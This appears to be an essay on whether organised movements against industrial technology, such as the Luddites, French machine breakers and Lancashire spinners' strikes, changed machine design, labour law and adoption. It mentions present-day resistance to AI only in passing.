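# Whether cultural movements against industrial technology changed what was built, and what that suggests for AI

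## What counts as a movement changing a technology

Since the early nineteenth century, people have broken industrial machines, gone on strike and preached against them, lobbied for laws on their use, and designed alternatives. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, destroyed machinery in the 1810s. Danish opponents of nuclear power built wind turbines. Residents of American towns now fight the construction of data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Historians, economists and sociologists disagree about whether such movements changed the machines, the rules for using them, or the speed at which they spread. The dispute now matters in practice because people who want to steer AI cite the older cases as precedents.

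Two common answers to whether movements change technology are too hasty. One is that the Luddites lost, and their resistance made no difference because the machines came anyway. The other is that the public always decides, because no technology survives unless people agree to buy it, operate it or permit it.

A movement can lose in the end and still change a good deal along the way. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi made this point about the enclosures of Tudor England, in which landlords fenced off open fields and commons and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. The Crown tried to restrain enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s but failed to stop it, and nineteenth-century historians concluded that the laws had been useless. Polanyi replied that the laws were meant to slow the change, since its pace decided whether people driven off the land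 had time to find other work. His evidence is thin. He concedes that the laws never seemed to obstruct enclosure seriously, and he gives no figures for how fast it went with the Crown's measures or would have gone without them. But his reasoning also applies to machines, even if he was wrong about enclosure. A delay of twenty years is half a working life, so judging a movement only by whether it won in the end can miss a large effect.

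The claim that the public decides makes the opposite mistake of crediting a campaign with whatever followed it. It also implies that campaigners win more clearly than they usually do. In a review of *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, the sociologist David Hess's study of American campaigns, Brian Martin (2007) highlights as a key finding that movements seldom win outright. Firms and governments make some concessions, but concede much less than the radicals wanted.

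### Who counts as a movement

A counter-movement is organised resistance to, or moral criticism of, the way a technology comes into use, whether or not it proposes an alternative. The term comes from Polanyi, who used it more broadly. He described nineteenth-century society as a "double movement" in which markets kept expanding and a countermovement kept checking that expansion in particular directions. The trading classes wanted prices to govern labour, land and money as they governed cloth. Those the market was hurting at the time, chiefly workers and landowners, opposed them through protective laws and restrictive associations.

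Polanyi's target was the market more than the machine, so his countermovement also includes farm tariffs and central banking. Nobody had to organise it. "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not," he wrote. On his account, the British social laws of the 1870s and 1880s came from legislators dealing with one practical problem after another, most of them convinced believers in free markets. Others have read him differently. Gareth Dale, in *Social democracy, embeddedness, and decommodification*, quotes a description of the double movement as a metaphor for class struggle, which would make organised groups central again. The difference matters because, if Polanyi's own reading is right, many protective laws would have come without any campaign.

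Hess's definition is the more useful one for organised movements. In *Social Movements and Energy Democracy* (2018), Hess describes social movements as challengers who want systemic change in a field, such as an industry, and who meet resistance from the incumbents who dominate it. He sorts them into four types by goal. Some want a technology stopped or phased out, as campaigners against hydraulic fracturing do. Some build or promote an alternative, such as renewable energy. Hess has no separate type for movements that accept a technology and bargain over its terms, but his other two types come close. One seeks to change who owns an industry and who makes its decisions, for example by bringing electricity supply under city ownership. The other seeks affordable access and decent working conditions, and would include a union negotiating over how employers may use a machine.

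In practice, movements mix these goals, and movements with different goals obstruct each other. For example, local opponents of wind farms clash with campaigners for renewable energy, and a utility can ally with its unions to undermine environmentalists.

Movements that build alternative technologies may also see them spread widely in a form the movements dislike. *Technology- and Product-Oriented Movements* (Hess, 2005) traces this pattern in nutritional therapy, wind energy and open-source software, where large established firms tended to take up the product activists had promoted and then redesign it to fit their existing systems. Hess calls the resulting fights over design "object conflicts".

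### Design, labour law and adoption

Whether that movement succeeded depends on which outcome one looks at, so it helps to keep technical design, labour law and adoption apart.

Technical design is what a machine or system does and how its makers build it. The political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) gives an example of a movement changing it in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*. In the 1970s the organised movement of disabled people in the United States pointed out that buses, buildings, sidewalks and plumbing fixtures shut many of them out of public life. Hardly anyone had intended this; it came from long neglect. Nobody was arguing about whether to have buses, but once the movement had raised the issue, a wide range of these things were redesigned.

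Labour law covers the rules for using a technology at work, including hours, ages, safety and who pays when someone gets hurt. Britain's Workmen's Compensation Act of 1897 is a small example. Before the Act, Polanyi recounts, an employer had the same legal responsibility to an injured worker as to a stranger. The Act made employers the insurers of their workers against any injury on the job. It didn't itself change any machines, though it presumably gave employers a reason to prefer safer ones.

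Adoption is how fast, how widely and on what terms a technology comes into use. *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (Mokyr, 1992) mentions a coalition of German blacksmiths, horse breeders and railway investors who set out to slow the spread of the car. By 1914 Germany, where the car was invented, made and owned far fewer cars than France or Britain.

Winner draws a similar line between design and adoption. People can decide whether to build something, such as a dam or a supersonic airliner, or they can argue about its features once it has been approved, such as the route of a power line and the shape of its towers. The features can matter as much as the decision to build. Winner cites the historian David Noble's work on two systems for automating machine tools. Their basic electronic and mechanical parts were similar, but the choice between them had large consequences for the struggle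 between managers and workers on the shop floor, which a count of automated tools in use would miss.

### What would have happened anyway

The German car example also shows the main difficulty, which is that crediting a movement requires knowing what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe that. Germany had few cars and a coalition against them, but incomes, roads, taxes and fuel prices also differ between countries, and Mokyr's footnote does not separate their effects from the coalition's. Similarly, a machine may spread late because it worked badly at first or because wages were so low that it saved little money, and a law that follows a campaign might have passed anyway.

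Polanyi pressed this last possibility hard. He lined up the years in which very different countries passed similar laws:

| Country | Factory inspection | Workmen's compensation |
|---|---|---|
| England | 1833 | 1880 and 1897 |
| Germany | 1853 (Prussia) | 1879 |
| Austria | 1883 | 1887 |
| France | 1874 and 1883 | 1899 |

The people behind these laws had little in common. In England, Conservative and Liberal cabinets alternated in passing factory legislation. In Germany, Catholics and Social Democrats both contributed to it. In Austria the Church's most militant supporters secured it, as did the Church's enemies in France. Polanyi inferred that industrial conditions had forced legislators to act. In a later chapter of *The Great Transformation*, he argues more generally that identifying the groups that brought about a change explains how it happened, but that its ultimate cause lies in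 external forces.

This is a good argument that such laws would have come eventually, but a much weaker one about when. Austria began inspecting factories fifty years after England. A later start to industry might explain that long delay, but so might a weaker movement. The four countries are also not independent trials, because legislators read each other's statutes.

Where the data exist, comparing places is probably the best way to check whether a movement made the difference. If two districts had the same wages, crops and distance to market, but only one had riots, a later gap in machinery is hard to attribute to anything else. Movements do not arise at random, though. Mokyr notes that industry declined in the western counties of England, where workers had organised well against machines. But he also says that resistance is best organised in old industries with long traditions, and an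 old industry may decline for other reasons.

Timing helps too. If nothing moved for decades and then a great deal moved within months of a campaign, the campaign is a reasonable suspect. The jurist A. V. Dicey, on whom Polanyi relied, ran a check of this sort on British social legislation. He looked for a turn in public opinion towards state intervention before the laws of the 1870s and 1880s, and found no trace of one apart from the laws themselves. He suspected that the laws had produced the later opinion. Anyone who saw the opinion and the laws side by side, without the dates, would have had the causation backwards. (Dicey's check has a gap of its own: a small, persistent lobby can move a parliament without moving the public.)

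Documents come closest to settling why a designer, employer or legislator acted. Winner's best case concerns the foundry at Cyrus McCormick's reaper works in Chicago. In the middle 1880s the company installed pneumatic moulding machines, new and largely untested, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The company's head, Cyrus McCormick II, was fighting the iron moulders' union at the time. The historian Robert Ozanne found that he saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the skilled workers who had organised the union local. Unskilled men ran the machines, and the castings were worse than before and cost more. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone. A historian who looked only for delays would miss this case, because organised workers caused an employer to adopt a machine, the opposite of what they wanted. Without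 the record of McCormick's motive, it would look like a failed modernisation.

Evidence about motive still needs care. Winner's most famous example is the roughly two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. He argues that the New York official Robert Moses specified them to keep twelve-foot buses and their poor and Black passengers off his parkways. Winner takes his evidence of this motive from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, including what a planner told Caro. The sociologist Steve Woolgar disputed Winner's political reading of the bridges, according to AcaWiki's summary of Winner's later essay *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*.

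### Determinism, social shaping and inertia

How much proof someone demands also depends on what they already believe about how technology develops. Technological determinism is at one extreme. Winner defines its naive form as the idea that technology develops from an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society to fit. That version is easy to dismiss, but part of determinism is sensible. New machines build on old ones, and once a cheaper process exists somewhere, producers who refuse it lose business to those who adopt it. A determinist can grant that a movement delayed a machine in one county and still expect the same machine everywhere a generation later.

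The social shaping of technology is at the other extreme. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) argued that machines, like scientific facts, are social constructs. They started from a rule in the sociology of science that the same kinds of cause should explain both the beliefs that won and the beliefs that lost. For machines, this means that "it worked better" cannot fully explain why a design won, because different groups want different things from a machine. Pinch and Bijker call this openness "interpretative flexibility". It ends in "closure", when the groups stop arguing and one design becomes the obvious one.

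*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* counts producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and "anti-cyclists" among the groups that gave the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s its meaning. People who disliked the bicycle therefore helped define it, which gives a counter-movement a possible route into design. The air tyre shows how indirect such routes can be. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the case, Dunlop thought the air tyre was the best cure for vibration. Few people liked it, and sport cyclists did not mind vibration, but they accepted the tyre once it turned out to be faster.

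Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that this approach has stayed centred on the agency of groups and done little to show how social structures influence technology. Winner, according to AcaWiki's summary, complains that a method built on "relevant" groups discounts people whom a technology affects but who had no say in it. That is a problem for studying movements, which often form because people have no say. Winner himself takes a middle position. He accepts that social and economic forces shape technology, but adds that if this were the whole explanation, the technical things themselves would not matter at all.

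Neither side says much about movements in particular. Adrian Smith (2006), in *Environmentalism and technology*, complained that the theory of how social movements engage with technology was underdeveloped. Mokyr is more definite. He treats technology as a system that resists change, much as a language does, and he thinks some resistance is healthy, since most new ideas are bad and nobody can tell in advance which. Opponents of an innovation almost always work outside the market, through licensing, safety rules and tariffs, or through strikes, arson and violence. Their chances depend on how much they stand to lose, whether the losses fall on a group compact enough to organise, and which side the government takes.

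The results of resistance vary a great deal. Mokyr writes that British handloom weavers were as threatened as any group ever was, but their riots in the 1820s did not slow the power loom. Workers in cloth finishing had far more success against the gig mill, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. Parliament banned it in 1551, the ban held until the last decades of the eighteenth century, and Parliament repealed it only in 1809. In Mokyr's view, Britain met plenty of resistance during the Industrial Revolution, but its advantage was a government that consistently backed the innovators.

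He also says that where resistance is strong, people stop proposing new ideas. This makes the effect on design hard to see, because adoption figures don't include inventions that nobody attempted.

Mokyr's scheme fits movements that oppose a technology better than those that build one. He extends it beyond threatened trades to intellectuals who object on principle, for instance because they fear the risks or environmental damage. But he sets aside E. F. Schumacher and Amory Lovins because they favoured particular forms of technology more than they opposed technology itself. Polanyi saw people buying time to adjust, while Mokyr tends to see a well-organised lobby of people who stand to lose, blocking a general gain. Both hold that political action can change the pace of change.

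Mokyr suggests that resistance contributed to Britain's loss of its technological lead after 1850, through an education system deeply hostile to technology and unions that learned to block new methods. He grants that resistance was probably not the most important cause, but he objects to dismissing it because its effects are hard to measure. The objection is fair, but an effect that nobody has measured could also be close to zero.

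## The Luddites and the textile machines of 1811 to 1817

Between March 1811 and early 1817, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England smashed machines in the name of Ned Ludd. Ludd was almost certainly a myth. In the story, he was a stocking-maker's apprentice who took a hammer to his frame after a scolding. The Luddites came chiefly from three trades with different machines and complaints, and some gained more than others, though they are popularly remembered as a single movement that hated machinery and lost.

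### Three trades and their machines

In the villages around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby, framework knitters made stockings and lace on hand-worked frames. Most rented their frames and owed the rent even when they had no work. Merchants called hosiers paid them by the piece. In *Engines of Mischief*, the historian Adrian Randall (2006) traces the unrest to falling piece rates, to speculators who crowded the trade by buying frames to rent out, and to a new use of the wide frame.

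A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube. The wide frame made flat cloth, which a hosier could have cut and sewn into stockings with a seam at the back. These "cut-ups" took little skill, so women and half-trained apprentices could make them. The knitters thought them shoddy and expected them to ruin the trade's reputation and its wages. But knitters had used wide frames to make pantaloons for years without complaint. Someone sent one hosier a letter, decorated with a gallows, to demand that he give out only work that was "full fashion full price and proper size". At Bulwell in November 1811, Luddites broke into a hosier's house after gunfire from inside had killed one of them. They smashed his wide frames and all his furniture but left the standard frames alone.

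Croppers in the West Riding of Yorkshire finished woollen cloth by cutting the nap, the raised fuzz on the surface, with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine and the shearing frame cut it. The frames never matched the quality of hand work, according to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004), but employers could run them with much less skilled labour. Knitters could accept wide frames if the price and the product were right, but croppers wanted the shearing frames gone because no price list would have saved their jobs.

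The cotton weavers of Lancashire and Cheshire opposed the power loom. Edmund Cartwright had invented one around 1787, but it was not a success, and power looms could not weave even coarse calico at a profit until 1811. The weavers asked manufacturers to limit their use, without success, and then decided to get rid of the looms.

### From petitions to attacks

The attacks followed decades of petitioning. In *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers*, which the Leeds newspapers carried in 1786, the workers complained that scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning, had thrown thousands out of work. Croppers could also cite the Tudor ban on gig mills, and knitters could cite a charter from Charles II that, as they read it, allowed only fully shaped stockings and even authorised the destruction of frames that made anything else.

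Large woollen manufacturers campaigned against the old statutes through parliamentary inquiries in 1803 and 1806. Parliament repealed the statutes in 1809, which left the croppers with no law to appeal to. Trade then collapsed as Britain blockaded ports under Napoleon's control, the United States retaliated by closing its ports to British ships, and the harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor.

Early in 1811, knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, got into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. The hosiers would not give way, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. In this first wave, which died down in February 1812, Luddites in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, according to Horn (2005), *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*.

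The Yorkshire croppers began by attacking small workshops around Huddersfield in February 1812. Magistrates advised woollen manufacturers to take their machines down before the Luddites came, as Navickas recounts in *Luddism, Incendiarism, and the Defence of Rural 'Task-scapes' in 1812*. Joseph Foster of Horbury refused, and on 9 April about 300 men wrecked his mill.

Two nights later, between 130 and 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds. Cartwright had been sleeping there for six weeks, and had five soldiers and four of his own workers with him. The mill had strengthened doors, spiked rollers, and vitriol to pour on anyone who got in. The defenders fired about 140 rounds in twenty minutes and kept the attackers out. Two of the attackers died of their wounds. At the end of the month, Luddites shot and killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on the road home from market.

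In Lancashire, crowds attacked power-loom factories in daylight, often on the same days as food riots. On 24 April they burned down the mill at Westhoughton, which held about 170 steam looms.

The Home Secretary introduced the Frame Breaking Act on 14 February 1812, and it was law by early March. It raised the maximum penalty for breaking stocking and lace frames from fourteen years' transportation to death by hanging. George Coldham, the Nottingham town clerk, opposed the Luddites but had warned that his informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a neighbour. Randall judges the Act useless for securing convictions, though he thinks the threat of hanging changed the mood in the Midlands.

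Troops did more to suppress the Luddites. Historians often put the force at 12,000, but Randall repeats an estimate of perhaps 35,000 that includes local militia. The authorities then used spies, night raids and harsh interrogation. The Nottingham court transported only a handful of men, but a special court in Lancashire sentenced eight people to death. Seventeen men were hanged after another special court sat at York in January 1813, three of them for Horsfall's murder.

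### What the attacks won

The knitters won temporary concessions on pay. On 26 March 1811, after two weeks of frame-breaking, a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended that the trade pay the "old prices" for fully shaped stockings. The agreement seems to have held over the summer but broke down in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to cut-ups. Attacks resumed, and in November the hosiers raised their offer, with some makers of plain silk hose adding sixpence a pair. The knitters published a list of the firms that had signed, implicitly threatening those that hadn't. Violence dropped again, then returned once it was clear that many hosiers would ignore the deal.

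This timing is fairly good evidence that the attacks produced the concessions, because demand was falling and the market alone would have pushed piece rates down. But the first agreement lasted about half a year and the second only weeks. Both failed because hosiers who signed could not stop others from undercutting them. Horn lists higher wages and a halt to cut-ups among the short-lived successes of English machine breaking. The records cover agreements more than earnings, so it is hard to say how much more knitters took home. Smaller waves of frame-breaking in 1814 and 1816 suggest that the grievances persisted.

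Binding every hosier to an agreement would have required a law, so the knitters sought one. In the spring of 1812 they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a petition to regulate the trade. A bill reached the House of Lords, which rejected it in July. Continuing disorder, including an attempt to murder a hosier in April, had made the lobbying harder. The attacks probably did the knitters more harm than good in Parliament, although Parliament had just repealed the woollen statutes and was unlikely to pass new ones for stockings anyway.

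In Yorkshire the attacks cleared shearing frames out of the small workshops. By early April 1812 most small masters who had bought frames had dismantled or lost them, and they did not try to bring them back while the disturbances lasted. Many had bought them reluctantly, to keep up with the big mills, which went on using theirs behind armed guards. Randall points out that this left the small masters to choose between bringing the machines back and losing their trade.

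The interruption was short. In 1817 the croppers told Parliament that Yorkshire had 72 gig mills, up from 5 in 1806, and 1,462 machine-driven shears, up from 100. They said that about a third of the county's croppers had no work at all. The croppers were asking for help, so they had reason to exaggerate, and some of the growth came before 1812. Even so, the increase is too large to be consistent with a long delay.

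The weavers gained the least, and no manufacturer agreed to limit the power loom. The attacks did put two factories out of action. The one at Westhoughton was burned down, and the firm at Middleton announced after two days of attacks that it would stop working its looms, reportedly because its insurers would not cover the losses.

Machine design hardly changed in any of the three trades. The knitters came closest to changing it because they were fighting over what a frame should make, but they did not get a different frame and kept the older product only for a while. The clearest design change was the addition of fortifications to the mills.

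### Bargaining by riot

Many writers conclude from this that Luddism was pointless. Richard Jones writes in *Yorkshire's Luddites*, published in History Today, that it "spectacularly failed in its goals" and completely failed to halt the spread of technology. He adds that this is no cause for regret, since the machines made cloth cheaper and freed workers for other industries.

In the best-known reply, *The machine breakers*, the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) separates two activities that are both called "Luddite". In the first, which he calls "collective bargaining by riot", workers had no special objection to the machine. They broke it because it belonged to an employer who was cutting their pay, and they might equally have burned his haystacks. In the second, they attacked a new machine because it threatened their jobs.

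Bargaining by riot made sense for people who could not easily strike. Knitters worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund and could not watch one another to see who kept working. Breaking a frame was certain to stop work on it, and it damaged the hosier's capital, because he usually owned or controlled the frame. In 1814 the Nottingham town clerk explained that knitters were striking against one firm because most of its workers owned their own frames, so the firm had no hold over them. He thought breaking frames was perhaps the most effective way to put pressure on firms that rented them out.

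Workers had won concessions by rioting and breaking machines before the Luddites. West of England weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727 and won something like a collective contract, which Parliament approved. Northumberland miners burned pit-head machinery in the 1740s and won a sizeable wage rise. Hobsbawm claims only that rioting was at least as effective as any other means such workers had, and that its success should be judged by how well it kept employers from cutting wages.

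That is a fair standard, and by it the knitters' campaign of 1811 was a modest success for about half a year. But the victories Hobsbawm cites come mostly from the eighteenth century, when the government could still tell both sides to settle. By 1812 it was sending troops. Randall describes the change as the end of an older understanding in which disorder led to negotiation. The croppers and weavers had no one left to negotiate with. Hobsbawm's reading therefore explains why workers broke machines better than it shows that breaking them still worked in 1812.

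He is more cautious about attacks on new machines. He writes that they could not stop industrial capitalism but could delay particular machines in particular places. This happened less often than one might expect, because employers usually introduced machines when trade was good and jobs were plentiful. By the next slump, other workers had jobs running the machines, and the displaced men were outsiders. He adds that employers were often half-hearted about new machines. A machine rarely paid at once, and small masters feared the big firms that could afford it, so a riot could give them an excuse to drop a machine they had never wanted. He says it is impossible to settle how much of any delay was due to the rioters and how much to such employers.

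### The West of England and Yorkshire

The best British test of whether resistance delayed machines comes from the woollen trade before the Luddites, where two regions faced the same finishing machines under the same national law. *Before the Luddites*, Randall's earlier book on this case, argues that the character of the local community determined how workers responded to a machine.

In the West of England, chiefly Wiltshire, Somerset and Gloucestershire, shearmen did the same job as the croppers. Between 1799 and 1802 they fought the gig mill and shearing frame. In three months of 1802 the Wiltshire men burned hayricks, barns and kennels, cut down clothiers' trees, and attacked mills. Horn reports that gig mills did not return there until after 1815. According to an 1816 petition quoted by Hobsbawm, Trowbridge had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war, but their number was now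 rising every day. In Yorkshire, shearing frames were already slowly entering the Huddersfield district by 1803. Horsfall installed his in 1807, and Cartwright followed from 1809.

So the West held out for at least a decade longer than the most advanced part of Yorkshire, a gap too large to dismiss. Randall thinks fear of retaliation slowed the frames in Yorkshire too, which means the gap understates what resistance achieved in the two regions together.

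Resistance in the western counties seems to have delayed the finishing machines, but the claim that this delay ruined the region's industry is much weaker, because those machines handled only the last stage of making cloth. The region did decline, as Mokyr noted, while Yorkshire's woollen trade grew. Western workers had also fought spinning machinery in 1776 and the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving, in 1785 and 1792, so the region may have lost ground at several stages of production. But Yorkshire had been gaining on the West for most of the eighteenth century, before the fight over shearing. It had cheaper coal, and its trade rested more on small independent clothiers, who could put some new machines to use themselves, while many western workers had machinery brought in by their employers. Those differences help explain both the West's stronger resistance and its decline.

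### Machine breaking in revolutionary France

Horn makes a far larger claim about France, where he thinks machine breaking altered the course of industrialisation. French manufacturers were mechanising quickly in the late 1780s, with government help. Between July and October 1789, crowds in and around Rouen destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently bought in England or built on English models.

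In September a crowd in Troyes murdered the mayor, whom placards had accused of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though the ban put at least 800 people out of work. Several leading firms quietly dropped plans to buy Arkwright spinning machines and moved into linen and fine hand-woven cotton.

Horn's explanation is that British manufacturers could count on soldiers and judges, while French ones faced crowds that had just helped to bring down a regime, and officials who were afraid of them. James Hargreaves started again in Nottinghamshire, a county known for machine breaking, after a mob destroyed his spinning jenny in Lancashire in 1767 and a crowd dismantled more of his machines in 1769. In the French metalworking town of Saint-Étienne, fork-makers wrecked Jacques Sauvade's new workshop. The troops arrived too late, perhaps on purpose, and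 Sauvade recovered 1,500 of the 5,000 livres he had invested. Most French textile manufacturers, Horn argues, then put off mechanising until Napoleon took power at the end of 1799, and by 1815 France was about a generation behind Britain.

There is good local evidence that hostility to machines discouraged investment. In August 1791 manufacturers in Troyes wrote that they had stopped investing in machines because rioters attacked them so often. The manufacturers were asking the National Assembly for money at the time, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the danger, but officials in other towns reported much the same. In 1796 administrators in northern France complained that popular hostility to machines had led merchants to lose interest in cotton.

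The national claim is weaker. Charles Ballot, an earlier historian of French machinery, concluded that workers' hostility was not a serious obstacle, and Frank Manuel, who studied machine breaking in France, agreed. The French state was also able to respond. It hanged six people for the August riots in Rouen, and a law of 1791 compensated owners for broken machines. After that year machine breaking almost vanished in France until 1814, so Horn's claim holds only if the fear of it lasted for most of a decade after the riots.

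War is the larger problem. Horn himself blames it, along with shortages of raw materials and skilled labour, for France's failure to catch up under Napoleon. France was also at war for most of the 1790s, and from 1793 it was fighting Britain, which supplied its best machines. Britain was already ahead before the riots began, which is why the machines that crowds burned in Rouen included English ones.

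Two of Horn's cases don't fit a simple contrast between Britain and France. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have kept mechanised spinning out of that town for a generation, despite Britain's strong state. Sauvade moved his fork-making to Mirecourt, in eastern France, where the trade prospered into the nineteenth century. Riots could push a machine out of one French town without keeping it out of France. They probably held back spinning in Troyes and parts of Normandy in the early 1790s. To tell whether they changed the path of French industry, we would need to compare towns that rioted with similar towns that didn't, and Horn doesn't do this.

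### The word "Luddite"

Randall thinks the Victorians, who were proud of their industry, largely invented the use of "Luddite" for someone who blindly opposes machines. E. P. Thompson made the best-known attempt to undo it in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), where he set out to rescue the croppers and others from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He granted that their hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking, but he objected to judging people only by whether later events proved them right.

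The argument over the word "Luddite" now extends to AI. In *Get with the times*, a piece for the American broadcaster NPR, Bowman (2026) notes that people often use the word as an insult for technophobes and looks back at what the original Luddites wanted. The accompanying photograph shows a protester outside OpenAI's headquarters at a demonstration for a pause in AI development. Binfield argued that calling oneself a Luddite today is as much a mistake as using the word to mock someone else, because both ignore the particular conditions of the 1810s.

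That seems too strict, since people compare periods all the time. But his complaint does identify something that modern admirers tend to overlook. The knitters opposed only the way employers used machines, as defenders usually say of the Luddites in general, but the croppers wanted to get rid of the shearing frame no matter who owned it.

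## Spinners' strikes and the invention of the self-acting mule

The mule spinners of the Lancashire and Cheshire cotton mills went on strike rather than break their machines, because their wages and bargaining power came from working them. During a strike in 1824, mill owners asked an engineer for a mule that would do the hardest part of the spinner's job by itself, and he built one. The strikers thus changed the design of spinning machinery, but in a way that threatened the source of their wages and bargaining power.

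### What a hand spinner did

Samuel Crompton's mule, invented in 1779, made yarn in a repeating cycle. Rollers drew out loose ropes of cotton and fed them to rotating spindles on a moving carriage. When the carriage reached the end of its run, everything stopped, and the spinner turned the spindles backwards to free the yarn from their tips. He then pushed the carriage back in with the spindles turning forwards again, using a wire to guide the new yarn onto a package called a cop. If he built the cop badly, the yarn would break or jam in the weaver's shuttle. According to *Richard Roberts* (2002), a biographical chapter on the engineer who automated this work, a spinner might push the carriage back more than 2,000 times to fill one set of cops.

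Engineers had mechanised the first part of the cycle by about 1792, but every attempt to automate the winding had failed. Maw, Solar, Kane and colleagues (2021) calculate in *After the great inventions* that by the early 1830s one man could work two mules of about 300 spindles each. Two children called piecers helped him full-time, and a third came in occasionally. He paid them out of his piece-rate earnings and kept about 26 shillings a week.

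A few spinners could stop a whole mill. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles explained in *Richard Roberts by Samuel Smiles* that the rest of the mill's machinery and the jobs of the piecers and cleaners depended on them. The spinners often struck when trade was brisk and an idle mill cost its owner most. Smiles sided with the owners and called the spinners "refractory", but his account of their power is plausible.

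### The repeal of 1824 and Roberts's machine

Workers' combinations were already illegal under the law of conspiracy when the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made prosecutions quicker. Workers still formed unions and went on strike, but the authorities broke the great textile strikes of 1818 and 1819 by jailing the union leaders.

Parliament repealed the Acts in 1824 with very little debate, as Aurich and Dittmar (2023) recount in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*. The repeal's chief architect, Francis Place, believed that only legal oppression held unions together and that they would now fall apart. Strikes surged instead. In 1825 Parliament restored some of the restrictions but left unions legal.

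Spinners at Hyde, near Manchester, had been on strike for three months when a group of mill owners called on the machine maker Richard Roberts. By his own account, he told them he knew nothing about spinning and declined, then declined again when they came back. Before their third visit they won over his business partner, Thomas Sharp, and this time Roberts agreed. The 2002 chapter suggests that he may have been reluctant to take work away from skilled men. Smiles thought he had been waiting until he was sure he could do it.

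The work took Roberts four months, and he patented the machine in March 1825. A camshaft started each stage of the cycle at the right moment. A sloping guide moved the wire that laid the yarn on the cop, and the positions of that wire and a second one controlled the winding speed as the cop thickened. Roberts finished the first self-acting mule on 16 July 1825, and his works caught fire the next day. People suspected arson, but nobody proved it.

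Roberts's testimony is unusually direct evidence of why someone designed a machine, but it is weaker evidence of whether the self-acting mule would have been developed without the strikes. William Strutt of Derby and William Kelly of New Lanark had already built self-acting mules, without practical success, so the idea appealed to mill owners even without a strike. Grace's Guide's *Richard Roberts* also records that Maurice de Jongh of Warrington patented one on the same day as Roberts. The same strikes may have prompted both men, or better machine-building may have made the problem solvable.

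The 1825 mule also wound yarn poorly, and Roberts's firm made few. Roberts reworked the controls under a second patent in 1830, long after the Hyde strike. Sales were still slow, and by 1839 the firm had recovered only £7,000 of the £12,000 it had spent on the second patent. The industry would probably have acquired the machine without the strike, but some years later.

Mill owners who adopted the machine later sometimes had other reasons. In 1836 a newspaper reported that owners around Preston were thinking of converting their mules. Their chief aim was to hire adults as piecers, partly because the latest Factory Act had restricted the employment of children.

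### Marx and induced invention

Karl Marx used the self-acting mule as an example of a general rule. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847) he wrote that strikes "have regularly given rise to the invention and application of new machines", and in *Capital* he called machinery "the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes". He was claiming that conflict produces inventions and that employers then use them to defeat workers. The evidence is stronger for one of these claims than for the other.

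Induced invention is economists' term for invention that responds to an economic or social pressure. In the usual version, which goes back to John Hicks in 1932, the pressure is rising wages, which lead inventors to look for ways to use fewer workers. The self-acting mule doesn't fit this well, because spinners' wages had not risen before Roberts invented it. The owners wanted production that a strike could not stop. Mokyr has made the same point about the period's inventions in general, arguing that machines were not always cheaper than workers who went on strike but were easier for owners to control.

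In *Industrial conflict as a source of technical innovation* (1982), Kristine Bruland argued from three case studies that labour conflict had produced new technology. Aurich and Dittmar give further examples from outside cotton spinning. A wool carders' strike in 1833 led to a wool-combing machine, and a boilermakers' strike in 1837 led the engineer William Fairbairn to develop a riveting machine. Smiles describes another machine by Roberts, which punched holes in iron plates. Contractors for a railway bridge at Conway got him to build it in 1848, when they were struggling with organised workmen.

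Examples like these are easy to collect because people remember strikes that led to famous machines, so we can't use them to estimate how many strikes led to no new machine.

### Counting strikes and patents

Aurich and Dittmar tried to answer that in a preliminary draft dated July 2023. They sorted English patents from 1790 to 1849 into 21 industries and counted the strike reports in *The Times* for each industry and year, more than 500 in total. Their regressions compare each industry with itself in other years, after removing effects common to all industries in a given year. A stricter version compares only years within the same decade, so that slow changes such as the growth of factories matter less.

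Each additional strike report was associated with 1.2% more patents in the same industry and year, and with 2.3% more in textiles. After 1824, the link in textiles became stronger relative to other industries. The draft's introduction gives this extra effect as 7.6% per report, but its main table gives 5% to 6%. The total effect in textiles was smaller, at about 4% per report. At that rate, a year with ten extra reports would have had nearly 50% more textile patents.

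The stricter estimates imply these increases in patents for each additional strike report:

| | 1790–1823 | 1824–1849 |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| Other industries | 4.5% | 0.5% |

On these figures, the link between strikes and patents shifted towards textiles mostly because it nearly disappeared in other industries. In the looser comparison across all sixty years, the shift came mostly from a stronger link in textiles. Aurich and Dittmar argue that the old laws had weighed most heavily on the new textile trades, which would explain a stronger link there. It doesn't explain why the link nearly disappeared in other industries once unions were legal.

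The study deals well with some obvious objections. A boom might encourage both strikes and inventions, so the regressions control for output in seven industries and wages in four, in the current year and earlier ones. The textile result hardly changes. It also holds if the regressions leave out 1824 and 1825, when strikes surged after the repeal.

New technology can also cause strikes. *More Power to the People*, by Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, found that places in early twentieth-century Sweden that adopted electricity had more strikes afterwards. In the English data, strikes were followed by somewhat more patents a year later, but more patents did not predict more strikes the next year.

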